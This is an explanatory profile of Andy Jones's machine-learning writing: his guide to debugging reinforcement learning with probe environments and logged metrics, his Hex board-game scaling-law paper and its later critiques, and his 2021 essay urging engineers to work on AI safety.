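# Andy Jones's writing on reinforcement learning, scaling and engineering for AI safety

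## Andy Jones, his website and his guide to debugging reinforcement learning

Andy Jones is a British machine learning engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Before that, he worked independently in London and published the results on his website, andyljones.com. The site includes a practical guide to finding bugs in reinforcement learning programs, a 2021 paper on how strength at the board game Hex grows with computing power, and several short essays on AI progress and AI safety.

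The site covers varied subjects. On its front page, Jones lists a proof of a central theorem of reinforcement learning with less algebra than usual, an animation of a fast algorithm for n-body problems, and a program for controlling the fans on a graphics card. The site also has an interactive map of London rents and commutes, which he made in his first years out of college.

His writing turned towards AI safety in 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few written examples. He later joined Anthropic, where by his own account he has moved between projects as needed. He built much of the company's early reinforcement learning infrastructure and its sandboxes (sealed-off places to run programs), led its work on models that handle more than text, and worked on training large models. He also lists five Anthropic papers among his own, including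 *Constitutional AI*, on replacing human feedback with feedback from an AI, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, whose method he calls "the third worst way to align an AI". In *Horses*, an essay from December 2025, he says he was one of the first researchers Anthropic hired and writes about his job in the present tense.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, and strengthening the behaviour that earns reward. At each step the system receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. A complete run is called an episode.

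In modern RL, neural networks do the deciding. A policy network takes the observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. A value network takes the same observation and predicts the reward still to come, counting later rewards for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, often about 0.99.

The program around these networks has two halves. An actor runs the current policy in the environment and records what happens. A learner takes a batch of those records and adjusts the networks. If an action turned out better than the value network predicted, it has a positive "advantage", and the learner makes it more probable. The actor then runs the new policy, so the learner's output determines what data it gets next.

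All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, data or compute. A common form is L = aC^(−b), where L is the model's error, C is compute, and a and b are fitted to past runs. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%. Scaling laws matter more for Jones's later work. Compute comes up in the debugging guide mostly because broken programs waste it.

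### Why the bugs are hard to find

Jones published *Debugging RL, Without the Agonizing Pain* around January 2021. He starts from the idea that most bad RL bugs are wrong calculations, which don't crash the program. In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace a wrong number back to the line that produced it. This is harder in RL because a mistake in the learner produces a slightly wrong policy, which collects odd data, which then goes back into the learner. Within seconds every chart looks strange, and none of them shows where the error began.

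Checking whether the agent plays well doesn't help much in finding bugs, because performance varies a lot between runs of identical code, a correct program can fail on a hard task, and a buggy one can still learn something. Testing the components separately is also hard, because they exchange large arrays of numbers whose correct values nobody knows in advance.

Some experimental evidence supports this gloomy picture. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues gave 15 RL practitioners a short program containing five faults and marked where the faults were. After 15 minutes of debugging by hand, the participants had diagnosed 0.87 faults on average, and six had diagnosed none.

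### Probe environments

Jones's best idea is the probe environment, which gets around all three difficulties. It is a tiny artificial task that a correct program solves in seconds and whose right answer the programmer can work out on paper. He gives five to run in order.

| Probe | Actions | Observation | Length | Reward | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | 1 | Always 0 | 1 step | Always +1 | Value of 1 |
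| Predictable reward | 1 | +1 or −1 at random | 1 step | +1 or −1, set by the observation | Value matches the reward |
| Delayed reward | 1 | 0, then 1 | 2 steps | +1 at the end | Values of γ, then 1 |
| Choice | 2 | Always 0 | 1 step | +1 for one action, −1 for the other | Policy picks the better action |
| Choice that depends on the observation | 2 | +1 or −1 at random | 1 step | +1 or −1, set by action and observation together | Right action each time, value of 1 in both states |

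With a constant reward and a single action, the policy can't matter, so the task isolates the value network. If the network fails to learn the number 1, Jones suspects the calculation of its loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) or the optimiser that adjusts its weights. Another possible cause is that the program ignores the end of the episode and adds the discounted value of the next observation. It then solves V = 1 + 0.99V, which gives 100, so a learned value of 100 can point to this bug.

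To predict this reward, the network has to use its input. A network can pass the constant-reward probe by adjusting one number in its last layer, but here that would only let it predict the average reward, 0. If a program learns the constant reward but not this one, Jones concludes that backpropagation, the procedure that carries the error back through the layers, is broken.

The next probe tests delayed rewards. With γ at 0.99, it should give values of 0.99 and 1. If the program has passed every earlier probe, a failure here means that the discounting is wrong. Values of 1 and 1 suggest that someone left out γ, and values of 0 and 1 suggest that the earlier step's value doesn't include the later reward.

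The choice probe is the first to test the policy. If it fails, the remaining possible causes are the advantage calculation, the policy loss and the policy update. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. A policy that picks each action half the time earns 0 on average, so the two advantages should be +1 and −1.

The last probe tests the policy and value networks together. Each state is worth 0 while the policy chooses actions at random, and 1 once it has learned the right ones. If the policy improves but the value network's estimates don't rise, the program is probably still training the value network on experience from the old policy.

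Jones also suggests the reverse trick of using a "probe agent", which gets information it shouldn't have, such as the answer, to see whether it can learn even then.

The best independent evidence that toy tasks catch real bugs comes from *MDP Playground* (2019), a project that began before the guide. Rajan and colleagues report that small artificial environments revealed a broken component in an implementation of Rainbow, a well-known RL agent. They then found the same fault in more complex environments.

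But the five probes have a big gap, because they barely need exploration, meaning how often the agent tries actions it doesn't currently favour. Bouchoucha and colleagues collected 12 real faults from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and four of them concerned exploration. A program that estimates a value for each action and always picks the highest can pass Jones's probes without ever exploring. If it starts with the bad action, it learns that this is worth −1, and the other action, still valued near 0, now looks better. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025), an open-source RL library, includes a test that would help, in which the agent must keep trying until it guesses a fixed string of binary digits.

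On the other hand, the probes can expose things that automatic monitoring misses. RLExplorer, the tool that Bouchoucha and colleagues built to watch training runs for symptoms, diagnosed 10 of the 12 faults. One of its two misses was a wrong calculation of discounted reward, exactly what the delayed-reward probe is for. (The program in question had no value network, so its owner would have had to print the discounted rewards and check them by hand. On a two-step episode that takes a minute.)

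### "Assume you have a bug"

Jones observes that when an RL program doesn't work, people like to change the network's design or its hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that the programmer chooses. They are much less willing to believe they have a bug. Usually they do have one, so he advises looking for a bug first.

Jones also recommends starting from a reference implementation, a program that others already know to work, and comparing your own against it piece by piece. PPO, one of the most widely used RL algorithms, looks short, but *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists 37 details that go into a working version. A newcomer who codes it from the original paper will probably miss several.

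Jones also recommends some common fixes, such as scaling rewards to roughly −1 to 1 by dividing by a hand-chosen constant. If rewards run to 500, an early prediction near zero has a squared error of 250,000, and the resulting updates can wreck the network. Many programs rescale rewards automatically using running averages, but then the meaning of a reward shifts during training, which adds another possible source of bugs. In the quickstart guide on PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* page, Suarez likewise recommends dividing health by 100 if its maximum is 100, and scaling rewards the same way.

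Jones also favours very large batches and small networks. A small batch may consist mostly of one odd stretch of play, and the learner will adjust to it. A small network runs faster and is often enough for the simple tasks best suited to debugging. More recent work supports the advice on batches. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trace some of PPO's plateaus to loss estimates that become poor guides to the true objective as training goes on. Their remedy is to run more environments in parallel.

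Jones's warning that loss curves are a red herring is more contentious. He reasons that in RL the data and the targets keep changing, so the loss can rise while the agent improves. Yet participants in Bouchoucha and colleagues' study rated the loss check the most relevant of RLExplorer's checks, at 4.57 out of 5. Those ratings measure what practitioners consider relevant rather than what finds bugs, and the same researchers accept that the loss need not track performance. An exploding loss is still worth knowing about. Jones's point is strongest against people who treat a falling curve as proof that the code works.

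His firmest advice is about anomalies. He says an odd-looking chart needs an explanation immediately, even if the agent seems to be learning. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, an earlier account by a practitioner, gives nearly the same advice, which is to investigate whenever you notice you are confused.

### Three numbers to log

Probes test a program before the real run. During the run, Jones recommends logging many measurements, and much of the diagnosis relies on three of them.

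**Relative policy entropy** measures how random the policy's choices are. It is the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ p log p, divided by its maximum, log n for n actions. A policy that picks at random scores 1 and one that always makes the same choice scores 0. In a healthy run it starts near 1, falls quickly and then levels off. If it stays near 1, the agent is learning nothing, and the policy's targets or gradients may be wrong. A collapse to 0 means the agent has stopped exploring, and wild swings usually mean the learning rate is too high. Logging this metric therefore helps catch some exploration faults that the probes miss.

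**KL divergence** measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Jones compares the policy that collected a batch with the policy now learning from it: Σ p_old log(p_old / p_new). The value should be small and positive. In PPO, a large value means the data is stale. A very small one means the policy has hardly moved, so the learning rate could probably go up. If the value climbs steadily, the program may be recycling old experience. The full sum can never be negative, so a negative reading means the measurement has a bug too.

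**Residual variance** checks the value network. It is the variance of the prediction errors divided by the variance of the targets. A network that always predicts the same number scores 1 and a perfect one scores 0. A reading that stays near 1 means the network isn't learning to predict reward.

Bouchoucha and colleagues cite Jones's guide for several of RLExplorer's checks, including those on entropy, KL divergence and reward scale, and turn some of his advice into fixed thresholds. For example, the tool warns when the KL divergence between two successive versions of the model exceeds 0.1. In the second half of their experiment, participants used the tool for ten minutes and diagnosed another 3.13 faults on average. This is encouraging for the approach of watching internal signals, but the comparison favours the tool, because participants had already spent 15 minutes on the same program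 and the five planted faults were of kinds that RLExplorer checks for.

### Megastep and the value of speed

Six months before the guide, Jones released megastep, a library for building RL environments that run at a million frames a second on one consumer graphics card (GPU). It reaches that speed by simulating thousands of copies of a world at once on the GPU and by keeping that world very simple. Agents move around flat floor plans and see a strip of pixels one row high. The library was a modest success at best. Ecosyste.ms' *megastep* record dates it to 7 July 2020 and shows 140 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, with no changes to the code for more than four years.

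The target was a good one, though. *Megaverse* (Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues, 2021) passed a million steps a second in richer 3D worlds on eight GPUs. In 2023, Lechner, Yin and colleagues reached up to a billion steps a second on consumer hardware with Gigastep, a multi-agent environment.

PufferLib is the most useful comparison because Suarez reports simulation and training speeds separately. Each of his 12 environments, written in plain C, simulates more than a million steps a second on a single processor core, without a GPU. Training, which includes the learner's work, ran at 300,000 to 1.2 million steps a second on one gaming GPU in version 2.0, and at 3 to 5 million for small models in version 3.0. Megastep's million steps a second was a simulation speed, so it should be compared with PufferLib's single-core figure. Training speed determines how long users wait. A billion steps take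 more than 11 days at 1,000 steps a second, which is within the range Suarez gives for standard libraries on Atari games, and about four minutes at 4 million.

### How the guide has held up

Jones based the guide on his own experience and that of people he had helped, and he offers no controlled comparison. There is scattered support for particular pieces of his advice, and the guide has seen a fair amount of use. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, from the documentation of another open-source library, AgileRL, credits his post and supplies all five probes as ready-made code, with versions for images, continuous actions and several agents. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* opens with a similar check on toy problems with known best scores, and also recommends watching the policy's entropy. A student working through an online curriculum used the guide alongside the list of 37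 details (*DLC T6 RL*). Another practitioner's notes on the guide, *Debugging RL, Without the Agonising Pain*, date from October 2025.

The guide suits some users better than others. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), by Amin Nikanjam and colleagues, catalogues real bugs based on 761 items from Stack Overflow and GitHub. *muPRL* (2024), a project on testing RL software, points out that this catalogue mostly covers mistakes people make when they write an algorithm from scratch, which are the mistakes Jones's probes target. Someone who applies a reliable library to an engineering problem is more likely to get the settings or the environment wrong, and the logs and the reward advice are more useful for those mistakes.

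The bigger change since 2021 is that much RL now trains language models, where the policy already produces fluent text and an action is the next piece of text. Some of the guide's advice has to be adapted. Relative entropy won't start near 1, because the model already gives some words much higher probability than others. The final run can't use a tiny network, though a smaller language model can stand in during debugging. Some popular methods have no value network and instead compare the scores of several answers to the same prompt, so residual variance and the three value probes don't apply to them.

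KL divergence, by contrast, may matter more than it did. *Off-Policy RL* (2025) lists reasons why the model that generates the text often differs from the one being trained. Generation may lag behind training, the learner may take several steps per batch, or the two may run at different numerical precision. Comparing old and new probabilities on the same text directly shows how large the mismatch is. Splitting the system up to locate faults also carries over. In a talk on AI Engineer's site, a practitioner advises getting the best possible performance from a prompted model before any training, because broken tools and missing data are easier to find without a training loop.

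AgileRL has also written new probes for language models. In the simplest, the prompt never changes and the model must produce one fixed digit. In the next, the prompt contains a digit d and the model must produce (d mod 3) + 1. Another combines two digits, and the last has the model walk along a line over several turns. Each probe adds one difficulty, as in Jones's sequence. But the digit tasks give a reward of +1 if the right digit appears anywhere in the output, so a model that always writes "123" earns the full reward whatever the prompt. Some of AgileRL's scripts also measure exact matches, and anyone using these probes should check the exact-match results before trusting the reward.

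## How compute and board size predict strength at the game of Hex

The largest AI training runs cost far more than most researchers can afford. Scaling laws partly solve this problem, because researchers can fit them to small models and extrapolate to a large one. Work on scaling laws published before 2021 varied the size of the model but kept the problem fixed. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) asked whether cheap experiments on an easy version of a task could also predict results on a harder version.

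Survival & Flourishing funded the work. The project's code dates to September 2020, about six months before the paper, and has 1,450 saved changes, according to RepositoryStats' *andyljones / boardlaw* page.

### Hex, AlphaZero and Elo

Jones needed a game whose difficulty he could adjust, and Hex suits this well because its rules are the same at any board size. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex can't end in a draw, and the player who moves first wins with perfect play. Jones therefore had each pair of players swap colours, so that two perfect players would each win half their games.

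His agents learned with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a two-player game by playing against itself. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. It favors moves with good average results so far and gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it averages the network's prediction for that position into the value of every position on the path that led to it.

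The moves from this search are usually better than the network's first guesses, so the network trains to match them and to predict the winner. A better network makes the next search better. This cycle can take a program from random play to superhuman play without training on human games.

Jones measured strength with Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

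Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Jones gave a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Weaker players have negative ratings. His best agents roughly matched MoHex over 128 games.

### The experiment

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies of the models over the course of training and had every pair on the same board size play 1,024 matches, about 700 million in total.

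Jones used about 500 GPU-hours on rented consumer graphics cards for training and another 100 on two of his own cards for the matches. The fastest agent on the 9×9 board came within 50 Elo of perfect play after about three hours of training on one card.

Jones has since acknowledged a bug in how the code calculates a constant in the tree search. He thinks it probably affects the results, but has left it in so that the code still reproduces the paper. The same bug was present for every board size, so the overall pattern may well still hold, but the exact numbers are less reliable.

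### The fitted formula

For each board size, Jones took the best rating that any model reached at each level of training compute. This is the compute frontier. On every board it starts flat at random play, rises in a straight line as compute multiplies, and flattens again at perfect play. He fitted all seven frontiers at once with five numbers. With b for board size and C for training compute in FLOP, they are:

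plateau = 570 − 270b

incline = 510 log₁₀C − 430b − 4,400

The predicted Elo is the incline, except that it can't fall below the plateau or rise above 0.

Setting the incline to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play:

log₁₀C = (430b + 4,400) / 510

On a 9×9 board this is 8,270/510, or about 16.2, so perfect play takes about 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOP. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute required by 10^(430/510), or about 7. If the pattern continued to 11×11, beyond the boards he tested, perfect play would take about 49 times as much compute as on 9×9, or roughly six days on a card that takes three hours for the smaller board.

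The same formula gives the point where training first beats random play.

| Board | Elo of random play | Compute to beat random play (FLOP) | Compute for perfect play (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5×10¹⁰ | 1.4×10¹¹ |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2×10¹¹ | 7×10¹² |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9×10¹¹ | 3.4×10¹⁴ |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 4×10¹² | 1.6×10¹⁶ |

Two of these trends don't match the paper's text. Jones writes that with each step up in board size, the compute needed to improve on random play grows by a factor of 4, and the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo. His fitted numbers give a factor of about 2.1 and about 270 Elo.

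The text's figures are also inconsistent with each other. On a straight incline, the gap should grow by the slope times the logarithm of the ratio between the two growth factors. With a slope of 500 and factors of 7 and 4, it should grow by 500 × log₁₀(7/4), or about 120 Elo per step. The fitted numbers agree with each other, so they are safer to use. The mismatch doesn't affect the slope or the sevenfold increase in compute needed for perfect play, which are the results people care about most.

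### Why twice the compute wins about two games in three

Jones summarizes the slope by saying that, on the incline, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The fitted slope is slightly steeper. Doubling compute adds 510 × log₁₀2, or about 154 Elo, which gives a win rate of 71%.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed Jones to a toy model with nearly the same behaviour. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two numbers wins two times in three. In general, a player with compute A beats one with compute B with probability A/(A + B). This matches the Elo formula if each tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 400 Elo points.

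Jones suggests that Hex might work in a similar way, with each agent holding a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute and the better strategy winning. He admits that the toy model's match with the fit could be luck. The match is also less close than the figures of 400 and 510 Elo suggest. An agent with ten times the compute should win 91% of games in the toy model and about 95% according to the fit, so the toy model predicts nearly twice as many losses.

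### Predicting larger boards from smaller ones

To answer his original question, Jones fitted the formula to small boards only and used it to predict the frontiers on larger ones. He measured the prediction error by residual variance, which he also recommends for checking value networks. The error started small and fell roughly exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) lists Jones's paper among those that lack validation of their predictions. This seems harsh, since much of the paper was about predicting results on unseen boards. Still, Jones tried several kinds of curve before he settled on this one. If he had already seen the results for the large boards when he chose it, the test was easier than a real forecast.

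He had also wondered whether performance would jump at some level of compute or board size, perhaps because an agent had found a key insight. He saw no jumps, though he notes that this could be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

### Trading training for search

The result that people now cite most came from a side project. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and lead author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, suggested that Jones also vary test-time compute, the compute spent when a trained model is used. The main experiments had fixed the search at 64 positions per move. Jones then let agents trained on the 9×9 board search between 1 and 512 positions per move.

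More search made the same agent much stronger, up to a limit. Jones then compared the combinations of training and search that reached the same rating. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute an agent needed by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position.

This surprised Jones, who had expected test-time compute to be much "cheaper". His explanation is that search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up. A small amount of search can therefore replace a lot of training, but the player has to repeat the search on every move.

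*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, repeats Jones's exchange rate between training and running compute and imagines a developer who has spent £1 million on training and £1 on running the model. For a single answer, raising the running budget to £15 makes more sense than raising the training budget to £10 million, because both would work equally well. But the extra training costs £9 million once, while the extra running time costs £14 per answer, so training becomes the better deal after about 640,000 answers.

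### Other games and other algorithms

Jones tested only one game, on small boards, with one algorithm. A frontier describes a particular family of models, and a better algorithm can shift it substantially. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo, credits the open-source program KataGo with a 40-fold cut in the compute needed to train a very strong Go player. So at least the intercept in Jones's formula shouldn't be treated as a property of Hex itself.

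Neumann and Gros (2022) ran the best test on other games in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five tokens on a board whose quarters rotate, and repeated each training run six times with different random seeds. Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until the agents approached perfect play.

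The relationship was still a straight line in both games, but the slope was much lower. Neumann and Gros express the slope as an exponent, the Elo gained per tenfold increase in compute divided by 400. The exponent is 1 in the toy model and about 1.3 in Hex, but it was 0.55 in both of their games. With that exponent, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins 59% of games, and winning two-thirds takes about 3.5 times the compute, so the "two in three" rule didn't carry over. Neumann and Gros don't know why the slope was lower, but suggest that the type of game or the design of the networks could be responsible. Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks, while they varied only the width.

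Elo is another possible weak point because it assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings are useless. Jones was aware of the problem and also compared his agents against a single top agent, which avoids relying on results from the whole pool. Neumann and Gros ran a stronger test in Connect Four, where a perfect solver exists. They made weaker versions of the solver by adding randomness to its moves, then rated the AlphaZero agents only on their matches against these versions. Strength grew with network size at almost the same rate as before, which is good evidence that the trend isn't an artefact of AlphaZero agents playing each other.

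Two years later, the same researchers raised a more serious challenge. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in Checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, bigger networks played better only up to a certain size, and beyond it they played worse. The agents hadn't simply reached perfect play, because Oware agents trained with different settings got higher ratings.

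They suggest that the cause is how these games end. Players remove pieces until one side has none, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions appear very often in the training data, even though a simple search can usually handle them. The largest Oware network's predictions for late positions kept improving during training, while its predictions for early positions first improved and then got worse. The network seems to have lost what it learned about openings, which matter far more.

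This explanation is incomplete, since removing late positions from the training data didn't fix the problem. But it suggests that Jones picked a favourable game. In Hex, as in Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces, so games don't converge on a few common endings. There is good reason to doubt that results from small-board Checkers would predict results on large boards.

### Tasks without an opponent

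Most RL tasks have no opponent and so no natural Elo rating. The usual measure is average reward, which can rise unevenly. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game. Scoring 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

Their solution is to measure performance by the compute needed to reach it. An agent's "intrinsic performance" I is the smallest amount of training compute with which any model in the family gets the same score. They found that it follows

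I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where N is the size of the model, E is the number of steps it has taken in the environment, and the other letters are fitted constants. If the model is too small, the first term dominates and more experience barely helps. If it has too little experience, the second term dominates.

In a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, Hilton and colleagues also varied how far ahead an agent had to account for rewards. This mostly shifted the relationship between compute and the best model size without changing its exponent. Jones found something similar in Hex, where a larger board shifts the incline without changing its slope. But intrinsic performance can't be used to predict what score more compute will achieve, because it is itself measured in units of compute.

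Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed that question by using Elo again. They had pairs of agents play the same levels of a single-player game and counted the higher score on each level as a win, an idea inspired partly by Jones. They tested it on StarPilot and on Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. Elo was much easier to extrapolate than average score. Their Craftax agent also scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark, compared with a previous best published result of 20.6%.

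For the largest runs, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the formula overestimated strength by about 80 Elo in both games. This is equivalent to overestimating the compute by a little over a factor of two, which is respectable for such a long extrapolation. The formula looks less reliable for Craftax, however, because the last tenfold increase in compute added about 98 Elo, while the fitted slope was 224.

Craftax also had the kind of irregularity that Jones looked for in Hex and didn't find. A smaller network briefly overtook a larger one, then fell behind again. Zheng and colleagues think this happened as agents gave up fighting enemies and learned to enter the dungeon. Agents were swapping one skill for another, so extra capacity helped little, and the smaller network could be trained on more play for the same compute. The researchers doubt that one scaling law will fit every RL environment.

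### Does the trade-off apply to language models?

Language models can also use more test-time compute, by reasoning for longer or producing several answers and choosing one. Researchers on this subject often cite the Hex paper. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) calls it a major prior work. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) cites it alongside a finding by Snell and colleagues that a small language model with well-chosen test-time compute can beat one 14 times larger at mathematics, and reports a similar effect in image generation.

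The general idea has carried over, but the exchange rate of 15 is much less dependable. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes an earlier study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who found too much variation between techniques and domains for a precise general rate. Their rule of thumb was that 10 to 100 times more test-time compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute.

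One comparison does come very close to Jones's number. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, looks at models that score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. A model with ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) to reach that score, against 111,300 for the more heavily trained model. MIRI describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is about 1.16 orders. The match is weak evidence for Jones's number, because it comes from one benchmark and the model with less training may well be smaller. If it is, each token takes less compute and the ratio in compute is below 14.

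The kind of training matters even more. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models in November 2025. He found that ten times more RL training was worth only about three times more test-time compute. To match a 100-fold increase in reasoning length, a developer would need 10,000 times more RL. (Ord also cites Jones for the claim that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Jones's own rate gives 225, though 1,000 is in the middle of Villalobos and Atkinson's range.)

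Jones's agents also learned by RL, and the training signal is one likely reason they got so much more from it than language models do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel points out that AlphaZero's kind of search suggests a better action at every move. A language model trained by simple RL may write 100,000 tokens and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, with little indication of which tokens helped.

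Finding a winning plan in Hex is hard, but anyone can check with certainty whether a chain connects two sides of the board. Answers to many of the questions people ask language models are harder to check. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a program samples several answers and a reward model picks one. In this analysis, extra test-time compute helps more than extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

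More recent work accounts for the trade-off when choosing a model's size and how much text to train it on. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the compute needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens, about 6ND, to the compute needed to draw k samples from it, about 2Nk. A smaller N reduces both. When developers expect to draw many samples, the best plan is to train a small model on far more text than they would if only training used compute.

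## "AI Safety Needs Great Engineers" and the recruitment of engineers

Jones ran the Hex experiments by himself on rented graphics cards. Experiments on large language models need far more software. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, he argued that AI safety was short of people who could write it. On 23 November 2021 he posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. He also posted it on the EA Forum, a similar site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good.

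Jones opens by claiming that major AI safety labs want to interview anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major machine learning library. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which the code's maintainers review before accepting.

Jones worked for Anthropic, which was hiring, so the essay was a recruitment pitch as well as an argument. Six days later, Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, an email to the Women in Machine Learning group, called the essay a "long-form pitch for the role". He had a motive to overstate the shortage of engineers, but he was also well placed to see it. He adds that several other AI safety organisations felt the same way, but doesn't name them.

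### Why safety research needed engineers

Until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Jones writes, people in AI safety could only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI and how to fix it. GPT-3 gave them a system to test. Jones thinks it plausible that GPT-3 already had some of the problems that more powerful systems would have, and that solving them in GPT-3 would help solve them in those systems, though he doesn't claim that GPT-3 was dangerous.

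These experiments run on custom software that is hundreds of thousands to millions of lines long. Until 18 months before Jones wrote the post, few people in AI safety had worked to develop the skills to handle code of that size. Anthropic would have liked more researchers and operations staff too, but Jones says the lack of great engineers was what limited its safety work.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, added a financial argument three months later. Its *Software engineering career review* points out that a single experiment on a very large model can cost millions of dollars, so even small efficiency gains are worth a lot. An engineer who cuts the cost of a $5 million experiment by 10% saves $500,000, more than most engineers earn in a year.

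The case for recruiting engineers depends on lessons from weak models applying to strong ones. If they don't, more engineers will produce more experiments without making later systems much safer. Jones says only that the link is plausible, and that the field should never consist entirely of experiments.

### The two-part test

Jones wanted readers to judge for themselves whether to apply. In the first half of his test, they consider whether they could add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. He thought anyone who could reach that point with a month or two of effort should also take an interest. Nobody has to actually submit the code. Jones likes this test because it closely resembles what he and his colleagues did all day. Someone who can get a change into PyTorch, a library that many researchers use to build neural networks,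 can probably get one into Anthropic's own code.

The other half is to give your thoughts on AI and the future. A nuanced, carefully considered answer passes.

Jones requires only that candidates be great software engineers and easy to get on with, criteria he drew from the people already at Anthropic. His list of optional traits includes experience with distributed systems (programs spread over many machines) or numerical systems, comfort with reading machine learning papers, and a rare speciality such as security or social science. Several of his colleagues had at most one of these optional traits.

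Caring about AI safety is also on the optional list, which is odd because Jones says Anthropic needs "aligned" engineers and half of his test is about the future of AI. A LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic would be interested in a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The reader was told that it would, but that such an engineer might not be interested in Anthropic. On the EA Forum, another reader asked why these organisations needed aligned engineers and got no reply.

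### Researchers and engineers

Jones thought many good engineers were applying for the wrong jobs. They pictured an organisation where researchers write interesting prototypes and engineers clean them up, so they applied to be researchers. Employers then judged them on things they were less good at. (One LessWrong reader said he would take this as the explanation for the rejection he had received from Anthropic five minutes earlier, for a researcher position.)

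Jones argued that large models had made that division of labour obsolete, because even a prototype now took serious engineering. Anthropic didn't distinguish sharply between researchers and engineers, and he saw the distinction fading at every industrial lab he knew. He offered four anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers had spent weeks studying learning curves and trying variations on model designs, while one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs on different machines call each other. The new hire who had most excited the company was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

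In another EA Forum comment, Jones reported the backgrounds of 24 technical staff at Anthropic. Twelve had PhDs: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had a PhD in machine learning, though the company had since hired two people who did. Among the other twelve, computer science graduates were the largest group. These figures support his claim that people could join without formal training in machine learning. They also suggest that the typical hire had a quite different background from an ordinary web developer. Jones doubted that the figures would generalise to other organisations.

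Job titles in 2026 mostly support his view. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listing covers both engineers and scientists, and applicants should be able to describe themselves as "both a scientist and an engineer". The UK government's AI Security Institute also combines the two in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role. Another listing, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, requires experience of complex software projects "beyond just research code".

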